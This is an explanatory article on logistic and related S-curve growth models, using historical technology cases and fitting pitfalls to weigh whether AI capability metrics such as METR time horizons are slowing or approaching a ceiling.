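# S-curve models of technological growth, and whether AI capability follows one

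## The logistic curve and the question asked about AI

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that the length of software task the best AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. This growth is exponential, meaning that the length increases by a constant percentage each year. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that an S-curve fits the figures at least as well, and that the curve's midpoint may already have passed.

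An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again towards an upper limit. Its lower part looks so much like an exponential that two people can look at the same chart and disagree about which curve it shows.

### The logistic equation

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838 as a model of population. Thomas Malthus had described populations that grow at a constant proportional rate for as long as nothing checks them. Verhulst added the check:

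dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K)

The left side is growth per unit of time. The term r x alone would give exponential growth at rate r. The bracket is the share of the ceiling K that is still unused. It is close to 1 while x is small, so growth is nearly exponential at first. As x approaches K, the bracket falls to zero. Biologists call K the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available food and space can support.

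To solve the equation, divide both sides by x(1 − x/K) and integrate. The left side then becomes ln(x/(K − x)), and the right side becomes r(t − t0), where t0 is the constant that the integration leaves open. At t = t0 the logarithm is zero, so x equals K − x, which makes x half of K. Solving for x gives the usual form:

x(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

K sets the height at which the curve levels off, r sets how steeply it climbs, and t0 shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Absolute growth per year is fastest at t0, the inflection point.

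Well before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 added to it, so the curve is approximately K exp(r(t − t0)), an ordinary exponential. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives nearly the same early path, so K is hard to estimate from early data.

Suppose a logistic curve starts at 1, with K = 100 and r = 0.7 a year. An exponential with the same start and rate doubles every 0.99 years. The two curves compare as follows.

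| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Proportional growth rate of the logistic, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 33 | 25 | 0.52 |
| 6.6 (inflection) | 99 | 50 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 270 | 73 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1,097 | 92 | 0.06 |

After three years the gap is about 7%, which ordinary measurement error could hide. After ten years the exponential is twelve times the logistic. The logistic's first doubling takes almost exactly a year, and the next four take 1.02, 1.05, 1.12 and 1.29 years. Going from 32 to 64 takes 1.9 years, and the curve never reaches 128. The climb from 10 to 90 takes about 6.3 years. The time from 10% to 90% of any ceiling is 2 ln(9)/r, so it depends only on r.

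The inflection point is easy to misread because many charts of AI progress use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios and the slope is the proportional growth rate. A logistic curve has no inflection point on that scale. Its slope falls from the start, imperceptibly at first, and is half of r at t0. In the example, an observer who counts points gained per year sees acceleration until year 6.6, while someone with a logarithmic plot and clean data could notice the slowdown in year 4 or 5.

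### Other shapes of growth

Doubling times are a convenient way to tell the main candidates apart.

| Curve | Growth per year | Successive doublings | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | constant | each takes twice as long as the last | no limit |
| Exponential | proportional to x | all take equally long | no limit |
| Hyperbolic | proportional to x² | each takes half as long as the last | infinite at a finite date |
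| Logistic | r x (1 − x/K) | each takes longer, and none that starts above K/2 finishes | ceiling K |

Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, in which the proportional growth rate rises over time. It can arise where a quantity speeds up its own increase, as when more people produce more inventions and the inventions feed more people. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in a finite time, which no real quantity can do, so the trend has to break down at some point, but it can fit a stretch of history accurately before then. Hyperbolic growth may also describe AI progress. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares linear trends with hyperbolic and other curves on four capability metrics, judging each curve by how well it predicts data held back from the fit. It reports strong evidence of acceleration on three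 of them.

The logistic curve also assumes that growth is symmetric, though growth toward a ceiling need not be. Its slowdown mirrors its take-off, and its inflection falls at exactly half of the ceiling, K. The Gompertz curve, which the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz devised in 1825 to describe human mortality, is asymmetric. Its growth per year is proportional to x ln(K/x), so its inflection comes at K/e, about 37% of the ceiling, and it approaches the ceiling gradually. Its proportional growth rate also declines visibly from early on, so a long straight run on a logarithmic plot is stronger evidence against a Gompertz curve than against a logistic.

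F. J. Richards proposed a more general family of curves in 1959. It can be written by replacing the bracket in Verhulst's equation with 1 − (x/K)^ν, where the extra parameter ν moves the inflection to K(1 + ν)^(−1/ν). The curve is logistic when ν = 1. When ν = 2, the inflection comes at 58% of the ceiling, and as ν shrinks towards zero the curve approaches the Gompertz shape. The extra parameter makes the family more flexible, but it has to be estimated from the same data.

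### What the AI charts measure

Each of these curves needs a quantity on the vertical axis, but AI capability has no natural unit. Most of the argument relies on three measures.

**Benchmark accuracy** is the percentage of questions or tasks in a fixed test that a system gets right. It is bounded between 0% and 100%, and in practice the limits are often narrower. A system that guesses scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and errors in the answer key can hold the best possible score below 100%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They add that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release, meaning that the best systems score too near the top for the test to distinguish between them.

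**The time horizon** is the measure behind the seven-month doubling. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced it because accuracy on any single test runs out of room. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from a second or so to 30 hours of human work. They timed professionals on most of them and ran each model about eight times per task. For each model they then fitted a logistic regression:

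probability of success = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon and β measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. For example, if the logarithms are natural and we take invented values of 1 for β and 60 minutes for the horizon, the formula gives 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task.

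This regression is an S-curve over task length, not calendar time, so its shape has no bearing on whether progress will level off. Calendar time enters only when METR plots each model's h against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that the fit does not use release dates, so the exponential trend in METR's chart is an empirical finding. The original paper put the doubling time at 207 days. On METR's later and larger task suite it was 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023, figures that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses in its own model. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the plotted values of h: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence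 interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert about two hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third and has mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so they are closer to a new hire's pace than to that of someone who knows the project.

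The tasks are also tidier than most work, and a computer can check whether they have been done successfully. Naam (2026) uses figures released by OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter and grow more slowly. METR itself has moved towards longer and messier tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The press report *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the result as continued exponential improvement where success is easy to verify, with models still short of humans on tasks that need judgement.

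The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, 41 in all according to Epoch AI, into a single score, much as examiners compare students who sat different papers. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope for that benchmark. Epoch estimates C, D and α together. In Epoch's example, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a difficulty of about 145, and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. As in METR's regression, the logistic function here relates ability to success and does not include time.

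The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary scale with no maximum, on which Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Percentage changes depend on where zero is set, so "exponential" is an awkward word for growth in the index. The ECI can still show whether the points gained per year are rising or falling. When Epoch launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation holds, linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon and is not evidence of a slowdown.

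### Three claims under one name

"AI follows an S-curve" can mean that growth will stop eventually, that growth is slowing now, or that growth will stop below some particular level. People switch between these meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Both sides of the S-curve argument agree that growth will eventually stop. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay that opposes most uses of the argument, accepts that physical or practical limits keep any process from growing forever. In the notation above, this means only that K is finite. K could be just above the level of today's systems or a million times higher, and knowing that it is finite doesn't help us tell which.

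Whether growth is slowing now is a question about existing data, but the answer can depend on whether growth is measured proportionally or in absolute terms. In year 5 of the worked example, the proportional growth rate has fallen by a quarter while the absolute gain per year is still increasing. Ge and colleagues claim that even absolute growth in the time horizon has peaked; their fitted curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR reports no evidence that exponential growth in the horizon has slowed.

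The most important claim in practice is about whether AI will reach a particular level. Kwa and colleagues ask when AI systems will reach a horizon of one month of human work, or 167 hours, and a plain extrapolation of their trend gives a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Claiming that AI will never get there means claiming that K is below 167 hours, and a slowdown is not enough to show that. The curve in the example has clearly slowed by year 8, when it is at 73, but it will still pass 90. Fast growth doesn't show that a level will be reached, either. In year 3 the same curve is still growing at 92% of its initial rate, but it will never reach 200.

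Dating the inflection constrains the ceiling only when combined with an assumption about the curve's shape. If the curve is logistic, the ceiling K is exactly twice the level at the inflection, so at most one more doubling remains from that point. If it is a Gompertz curve with the same inflection, the ceiling is about 2.7 times that level.

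## S-curves in the history of technology

Most of the S-curves that people cite from the history of technology describe adoption, meaning the share of farmers, households or firms that have taken up a technology. An adoption curve has a ceiling by definition, since at most 100% of households can own a refrigerator. Performance, meaning how well the technology works, may have no ceiling, or one so high that it makes no difference for decades. The share of firms that use AI must level off whatever happens to AI capability, so the many S-shaped adoption curves are weak evidence about capability. The evidence on performance is thinner and much messier.

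### How technologies spread

The classic case is hybrid seed corn, which American farmers began to plant widely in the 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to its rate of use in each state and crop reporting district, a subdivision the Department of Agriculture uses for statistics. The curves differed in what he called their origins, slopes and ceilings, which correspond roughly to t0, r and K.

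Seed companies had to develop hybrids area by area, because one bred for Iowa does badly in Alabama, and they began where they expected a large, dense corn market to repay the cost. Iowa's farmers had about a tenth of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, and Alabama's reached that share about twelve years later. Once suitable seed was on sale, a few farmers tried it and their neighbours could compare the yields. Adoption therefore sped up as more farmers switched, then slowed as fewer were left to switch. Griliches explained much of the difference in slopes and ceilings by the profit from switching. In Iowa, where the gain was large, adoption rose from 10% to 90% in about four years. Where the gain was small, adoption rose more slowly and stopped at a lower share, because some farmers had no reason to switch.

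According to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*, a summary of the paper, the curves accounted for 98% or more of the variation in the data. This fit is less impressive than it sounds because Griliches chose each ceiling by trying values until the plot came out straight, which he could do only because most areas were already close to levelling off. Looking back on this work, Griliches called time "essentially exogenous" in his use of the logistic, meaning that the curve rises with the date and the causes of adoption have to be explained separately. Griliches (1960) found the same shape in the spread of combines, corn pickers, balers and forage harvesters.

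Frank Bass, who taught marketing, put imitation into the equation explicitly. His *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) starts from the assumption that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The factor 1 − F is the share who have yet to buy. They buy at a rate p for reasons unrelated to existing owners, such as advertising, and at a further rate qF because of people who already own the product. Bass called p the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. If p is zero, this is Verhulst's equation with a ceiling of 1 and r equal to q, and sales can't start unless someone already owns the product. If q is zero, adoption doesn't follow an S-curve, because sales are highest on the first day and fall from then on.

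With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, ordinary values for a consumer product, the Bass model predicts that about 4% of eventual buyers will have bought after one year, 33% after five, 81% after ten and 97% after fifteen. Sales peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, or 6.2, when 46% have bought. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. The pattern has since appeared in so many products and countries that *Diffusion of New Products* treats it as an empirical generalization.

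Many new technologies also push an old one out. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, assumed that a replacement which has won a few per cent of its market will go on to take the rest, at a proportional rate that falls with the share still left to the old technology. If f is the new technology's share, this is a logistic curve with K = 1, and it can be written as

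ln(f/(1 − f)) = r(t − t0)

The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of the new technology to the old. A substitution forms a straight line on that scale from start to finish. Fisher and Pry found that such a line fitted a wide variety of past substitutions very well.

A forecaster can extend the straight line to predict later market share. Suppose a new material goes from 1% to 10% of its market in four years. The logarithm of the ratio between its share and the rest of the market rises from −4.6 to −2.2, or 0.6 a year, so the material should reach half the market 3.7 years later and 90% another 3.7 years after that. The forecaster can do this from the bottom tenth of the curve only because market share has a known ceiling of 100%, whereas the ceiling of a performance curve isn't known in advance.

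Even forecasts of adoption can get the ceiling wrong. *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, which extended the Fisher-Pry approach to several competing technologies, included a forecast of nuclear energy's market penetration as an example. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. Ceilings can also move as the technology improves. *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (Knudson, 1991) used data on semi-dwarf wheat in the United States to compare an ordinary logistic with a version that allowed for a shifting ceiling, changes in the technology and farmers who stopped using it. The more flexible version fitted better.

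### Why performance might level off

Richard Foster, a director at the consultancy McKinsey, made the best-known case for S-curves in performance in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted performance against effort, such as money or engineers' time, rather than calendar time. Early effort improves performance little, because engineers are still finding out what works. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) outlines the later stages of the theory. Once the initial bottlenecks are gone, performance climbs fast and attracts researchers and money. Later it slows, either because the technology reaches a limit of scale or size, or because firms start to invest in alternatives. Foster considered physical limits the most important, such as how much canvas a sailing ship can carry or how strong the fibre in a tyre cord is.

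If performance follows Verhulst's equation with cumulative effort in place of time, a unit of effort at 90% of the ceiling produces 36% as much improvement as it did at the midpoint. A company can offset that decline by nearly tripling its annual spending, which keeps performance rising as fast per year as it did at the midpoint. If the company cuts its spending instead, performance will plateau even far below the physical limit. A flattening curve could therefore reflect either an approaching limit or reduced effort, and a chart must also show effort to distinguish them.

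Foster concluded from this that a firm should estimate the limit of its technology and switch in time, because established firms keep investing heavily in a technology near the top of its curve while attackers start at the bottom of a new one. In the usual diagram, the new technology's curve starts below the old one, crosses it once and ends above it.

### Disk drives

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School checked the argument against the history of the disk drive industry in two papers in 1992. In the paper on components, he tracked recording density, the amount of data that fits on a square inch of disk, as manufacturers moved from ferrite read-write heads to thin-film ones. Density followed S-shaped paths, but they flattened at different levels in different companies. Some firms decided that ferrite was nearly exhausted and switched to thin-film heads, while others stayed with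 ferrite and got far higher densities from it.

Christensen suspected that the usual explanation sometimes had the causation backwards, and that the old component stopped improving because managers expected it to mature and moved their engineers to the new one. The firms that switched early gained no advantage over those that stayed with the old component, and newcomers were at a disadvantage in new components, contrary to Foster's picture.

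Christensen showed in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992) that newcomers did better with new architectures, or overall drive designs. When the 5.25-inch drive appeared, it held less than the 8-inch drive, and minicomputer makers had little use for it. Desktop computer makers wanted it because it was small and cheap. On a chart of storage capacity it would have looked worse for years, although it was already winning a market that the larger drives could not serve.

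### Steps and pauses in performance

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis collected longer histories of 14 technologies for *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), covering the markets for lighting, computer memory, monitors and printers. For each technology, they recorded the best product on sale each year, judged by the attribute that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps. Foster's theory led them to expect each technology to follow a single S-curve. They found something closer to a staircase, with long flat stretches and sharp jumps, and the curves of rival technologies crossed several times or not at all.

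Sood and Tellis report that gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. Even with 15 years of data, an observer could have mistaken the plateau for a ceiling. Monitors followed a similar pattern. LCD screens first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and passed them decisively in 2001.

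Some of the steps in Sood and Tellis's data come from how they measured progress. A firm may improve a lamp in the laboratory every month but release a new model only every four years, so a record of products on sale will show three flat years and then a jump. Any chart that plots AI models by release date will show steps for the same reason.

Sood and colleagues then turned the staircase into a forecasting model, Step And Wait, and compared it with the smooth curves. The model estimates how large the next jump will be and when it will come. Their data covered 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 technology-years in total. For each technology, they fitted every model to all but the last five years of data, then predicted those five years. They ran most of the models twice, once on past performance alone and once with facts about each technology and its market, such as its year of introduction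 and the number of competitors. The errors below are medians on a logarithmic scale, where 0.27 means a miss of roughly 30%.

| Model | Error, past performance only | Error, with market facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change for five years | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

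Assuming no improvement at all worked better than any smooth curve, S-shaped or exponential. This is partly because the test covered only five years, during which several of the technologies seem to have barely changed. With past performance as the only input, the logistic curve clearly beat the exponential. When the market data was added, the exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves did equally well, so the comparison gives no firm reason to prefer a curve with a ceiling to one without.

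The pace of improvement also varied enormously. Incandescent lamps, which date from 1879, improved by about 12% at a time, with almost 20 years between steps. Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months. It took 28 months to double, longer than the 13 months given by Kryder's law, the rule of thumb for hard drives. Technologies that arrived later tended to improve faster. Sood and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that newer technologies benefit from larger research budgets, better tools and more researchers.

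### What happened to costs

Cost data are smoother, perhaps because an industry's average cost reflects many small improvements that a record of the single best product leaves out. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) assembled inflation-adjusted unit costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They tested formulas by hindcasting. For each past year, they fitted each formula to the data available by then and compared its predictions for later years with actual costs.

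They tried six formulas, of which Moore's law and Wright's law did best. Moore's law, in the general form they used, is that cost falls exponentially with time, at a different rate for each technology. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, is that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so every doubling of total output cuts the cost by the same percentage.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They performed similarly because production tended to grow exponentially. If cost falls as exp(−mt) while cumulative production grows as exp(gt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. Data of this kind therefore can't be used to distinguish the two laws. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly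 ahead, and when one formula missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts go bad. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. In the simplest version, a forecaster who estimates the average from m yearly changes has an expected squared error, τ years ahead, proportional to

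τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five years of data, the formula gives 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year forecast, so the typical error in the logarithm is about three times as large for the longer forecast. In hindcasts on 53 technologies, a version of this formula that allows for correlated shocks described the actual errors well.

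None of the six formulas that Nagy and colleagues tried was S-shaped, so their study cannot show that exponentials beat S-curves. It does suggest that, over one to four decades, technologies seldom reached a ceiling soon enough to make an exponential forecast inaccurate. The sample favours that result because it leaves out technologies that stalled early and disappeared. Each technology needed ten unbroken years of cost and production data, and output in the database rarely fell much. The study also measured cost, which can keep falling after performance stops improving, as when a manufacturer halves the price of a lamp without making it brighter.

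Forecasters have also been too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of expert judgement with models based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

### Successive S-curves

A field can keep improving after one of its technologies reaches its ceiling, if a technology with a higher ceiling takes over. Suppose each generation of a technology has a ceiling ten times that of the last, and generations arrive five years apart. Each follows a logistic curve with r = 2 a year, so it climbs from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in 2.2 years. The generation with a ceiling of 10 reaches its midpoint in year 0, the one with a ceiling of 100 in year 5, and so on. Buyers always use the best product available.

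| Year | Best available performance | Growth over the year before | Leading generation's share of its own ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | | 50% |
| 1 | 8.8 | 76% | 88% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 11% | 98% |
| 3 | 10.0 | 2% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 11.9 | 19% | 12% |
| 5 | 50 | 319% | 50% |

The cycle then repeats at ten times the level, with 500 in year 10 and 5,000 in year 15. The envelope, the line tracing the best available performance, grows tenfold every five years, or about 58% a year. It doubles every 18 months, although every generation in it saturates.

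An observer in year 3 sees a mature product, growth of 2% and a perfect fit to a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10. The fit is accurate, but the conclusion that performance will stop at 10 is wrong. The successor already exists, with less than a fifth of the old product's performance.

If each ceiling is M times the last and generations arrive T years apart, the envelope grows by a factor of M^(1/T) a year. When ceilings rise tenfold every five years, that is 58% annual growth. Growth falls to 26% if generations arrive every ten years instead, or to 25% if they still arrive every five years but ceilings only triple. If no successor comes, the last generation's ceiling becomes the ceiling of the whole field. M and T depend on whether researchers have a better idea and whether somebody will pay to develop it, not on the shape of any one curve. One model in the dispute over METR's time horizons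 has a similar but smaller structure, with AI progress as the product of two S-curves.

### Moore's law and the airspeed record

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, proposed in 1965 that the density of integrated circuits doubles every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. The popular version uses 18 months. As Sood and colleagues point out, these differences are large, since doubling every 18 months gives a hundredfold improvement over ten years and doubling every year gives more than a thousandfold. Transistor counts have stayed close to the two-year version. Intel's 4004 processor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M2 Ultra, which joins two chips in one package, had 134 billion in 2023, an average of one doubling every two years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a direct test, in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processors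 from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual counts fell inside their prediction intervals.

Chipmakers kept the trend going by replacing the methods behind it. They print circuits with light, and the wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be, so they moved to shorter wavelengths, from 436 nanometres to 365, 248, 193 and, in mass production from about 2019, 13.5. When flat transistors began to leak too much current, Intel switched to fin-shaped ones, first selling them in 2012. Clock speed did level off, because faster switching produced more heat than the chip could shed. It rose about 5,000-fold between the 4004 and the 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 of 2004, but twenty years later the fastest desktop processors ran at only about 6 gigahertz. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

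The succession also had steady funding. Moore suggested that his law had become partly self-fulfilling, because chipmakers invested heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors did.

Aircraft speed had a similar run and then stopped. These are some of the official absolute records for crewed aircraft.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 41 |
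| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 204 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71A | Turbojet | 3,530 |

These numbers combine at least two S-curves. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and piston aircraft never got far past their 1939 record. In 1989 a modified Grumman Bearcat set a piston record of 850 km/h, 13% faster than the record fifty years earlier. By then jets had long since raised the overall record to four times that speed.

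The air speed record doubled about every eleven years from 1906 to 1976. Another fifty years at that rate would have taken it to around 85,000 km/h, roughly twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity, but the record the SR-71 set in 1976 still stands. There was little sign of the slowdown in the earlier figures. The record rose at a faster proportional rate between 1956 and 1965 than between 1939 and 1956, then gained only 6% over the next eleven years.

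Heat was one obstacle to flying faster. At three times the speed of sound, air friction heats an aircraft's skin enough to weaken aluminium, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly of titanium, and the air entering the engines is nearly as hot as they can stand. Rocket engines were faster. The X-15, a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried into the air, reached 7,274 km/h in October 1967, but the official record excludes aircraft that cannot take off by themselves, and nobody went on to build a faster one that could. Rockets offered a third S-curve, but no customer wanted to pay for it. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's reconnaissance work and the US Air Force retired it in the 1990s, while airlines found that few passengers would pay even for twice the speed of sound.

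### What to expect of a new technology

When a technology's performance has grown exponentially for some years, the safest short-term forecast is that the growth will continue, with some pauses and a margin of error that widens quickly. The method in use will eventually reach diminishing returns. Whether overall performance then slows depends on the method that succeeds it, and a curve fitted to past performance contains almost no information about a successor that has not yet affected that performance.

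Evidence from outside the growth curve is more useful for forecasting than the curve itself. Aircraft engineers in the 1930s knew why propellers would fail near the speed of sound, and could work out roughly at what speed, long before the speed record flattened. Chipmakers could identify several of the shorter wavelengths of light that lithography would use next. A forecaster can best argue for a ceiling by naming the mechanism that imposes it and explaining why no other method avoids it. Someone who expects growth to continue needs to name the successor technology and the people who will pay for it.

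These precedents also fit AI loosely. METR's time-horizon series begins in 2019, so it is shorter than the shortest series that Nagy and colleagues accepted. Its seven-month doubling time is equivalent to growth of about 230% a year, while wireless data transfer, the fastest technology in the exponential fits of Sood and colleagues, grew about 82% a year. The comparison is rough because task length and megabits per second are different kinds of quantity. Still, growth at METR's rate would reach a given ceiling much sooner. A ceiling a thousand times above the present level is about ten doublings away, which takes twenty years at the pace of Moore's law and about six at METR's.

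## Estimating an inflection point and a ceiling before they arrive

Griliches could estimate the ceilings of his corn curves because most districts had nearly reached theirs. Forecasters usually want to estimate the ceiling while growth is still fast, but the data at that stage contain very little information about where growth will stop.

### Why early data do not identify the ceiling

Early on, a logistic curve with ceiling K and inflection point t0 is close to the exponential K exp(−r t0) exp(rt). Early measurements can pin down r and the product K exp(−r t0), which is the exponential's height at t = 0, but not K and t0 separately, because doubling K and moving t0 later by ln(2)/r leaves the product unchanged. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that different parameter values fit the data about equally well.

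Two example curves both have r = 1 a year. The first has a ceiling of 100 and an inflection point at t = 5. The second has a ceiling of 1,000 and an inflection point at t = 5 + ln(10), or about 7.30.

| Year | K = 100, t0 = 5 | K = 1,000, t0 = 7.30 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.669 | 0.673 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 4.74 | 4.95 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 12% |
| 4 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 32% |
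| 5 | 50 | 91 | 82% |
| 10 | 99 | 937 | 843% |

A logistic curve lies below the exponential it started on by the fraction x/K, where x is its current level and K is its ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, it is 5% below the exponential. Someone whose measurements are accurate to within 10% therefore has little chance of noticing the ceiling until the curve has passed 10% of it.

In practice, telling a logistic curve from an exponential takes even longer, because the forecaster also has to estimate r. An exponential that starts at 0.68 and grows at a rate of 0.96 instead of 1 stays within about 2% of the K = 100 curve up to year 3, when that curve has reached 12% of its ceiling. By year 5, the exponential is two thirds higher than the curve.

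The date of the inflection is easier to estimate than the ceiling. Raising the ceiling K tenfold delays the inflection t0 by only ln(10)/r, the time the exponential needs to grow tenfold. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, as AI time horizons did between 2019 and 2025, that delay is just under two years. A forecaster can therefore be roughly right about when growth will slow even if their estimate of the ceiling is off by a factor of ten. Forecasters can also avoid fitting a curve by using a rule of thumb such as Lindy's law, which estimates how long a trend will last from how long it has lasted already.

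### What a slowdown looks like

A falling slope on a logarithmic plot is the sign to look for, because the slope starts to fall while yearly gains are still increasing. The slope is r(1 − x/K), so it has fallen by only a tenth at 10% of the ceiling and by a quarter at 25%.

A forecaster can also plot the growth rate against the level reached. On a logistic curve, the points lie on a straight line that starts at r and reaches zero at K, so extending the line gives an estimate of the ceiling. If a quantity grows at 40% a year when its level is 20 and at 30% a year when its level is 40, the line reaches zero at 100. An error of three percentage points in the second growth rate would change this estimate by about a fifth or a third, since the ceiling is about 82 if the true rate was 27% and about 134 if it was 33%.

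Those figures also assume that the curve is logistic. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls linearly with the logarithm of the level, so the same two readings, 40% at 20 and 30% at 40, give a ceiling of 320. Both curves fit the two readings equally well, so the readings give no reason to prefer a ceiling of 100 to one of 320.

A percentage growth rate that rises steadily, apart from disturbances, rules out a single logistic over that period, because a logistic's percentage rate falls continuously from the start. The statistician Udny Yule made this point in his 1925 presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, long extracts of which appear in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997). He thought a population with a rising rate might be passing from a slow cycle of growth to a faster one, as when a farming country industrialises, or might be a mixture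 of two populations on separate curves. Growth may still follow another logistic later.

A falling growth rate doesn't establish a ceiling, because growth can shift from one exponential to a slower one and continue indefinitely. For a while, a chart of that shift looks just like the approach to a limit.

### How the method of fitting changes the answer

To fit a curve, a forecaster chooses a loss function, which measures the total error between the curve and the data, and finds the parameters that minimize it. The usual choice is least squares, which adds up the squared errors. The forecaster must also choose whether to measure errors in raw units or on a logarithmic scale, which matters a lot for growing quantities.

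If a series doubles every year from 1 to 512 and every reading has an error of about 10%, the typical error in raw units is 0.1 on the first reading and 51 on the last. The last reading then accounts for three quarters of the expected total squared error, and the last three for 98%. With errors measured in logarithms instead, each of the ten readings accounts for a tenth of the total.

If the series doubles exactly except for a final reading that is 20% low, at 410 instead of 512, a least-squares fit to the raw values gives a logistic curve with a ceiling of about 800 and an inflection almost exactly at the last reading. Fitting the logarithms instead gives a ceiling of about 1,800. Both ceilings result from the one bad reading, because the underlying series has none. Any claim that an inflection has just occurred, such as Ge and colleagues' date of June 2025 for AI time horizons, can depend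 on whether the curve was fitted to raw values or logarithms, as well as on the data.

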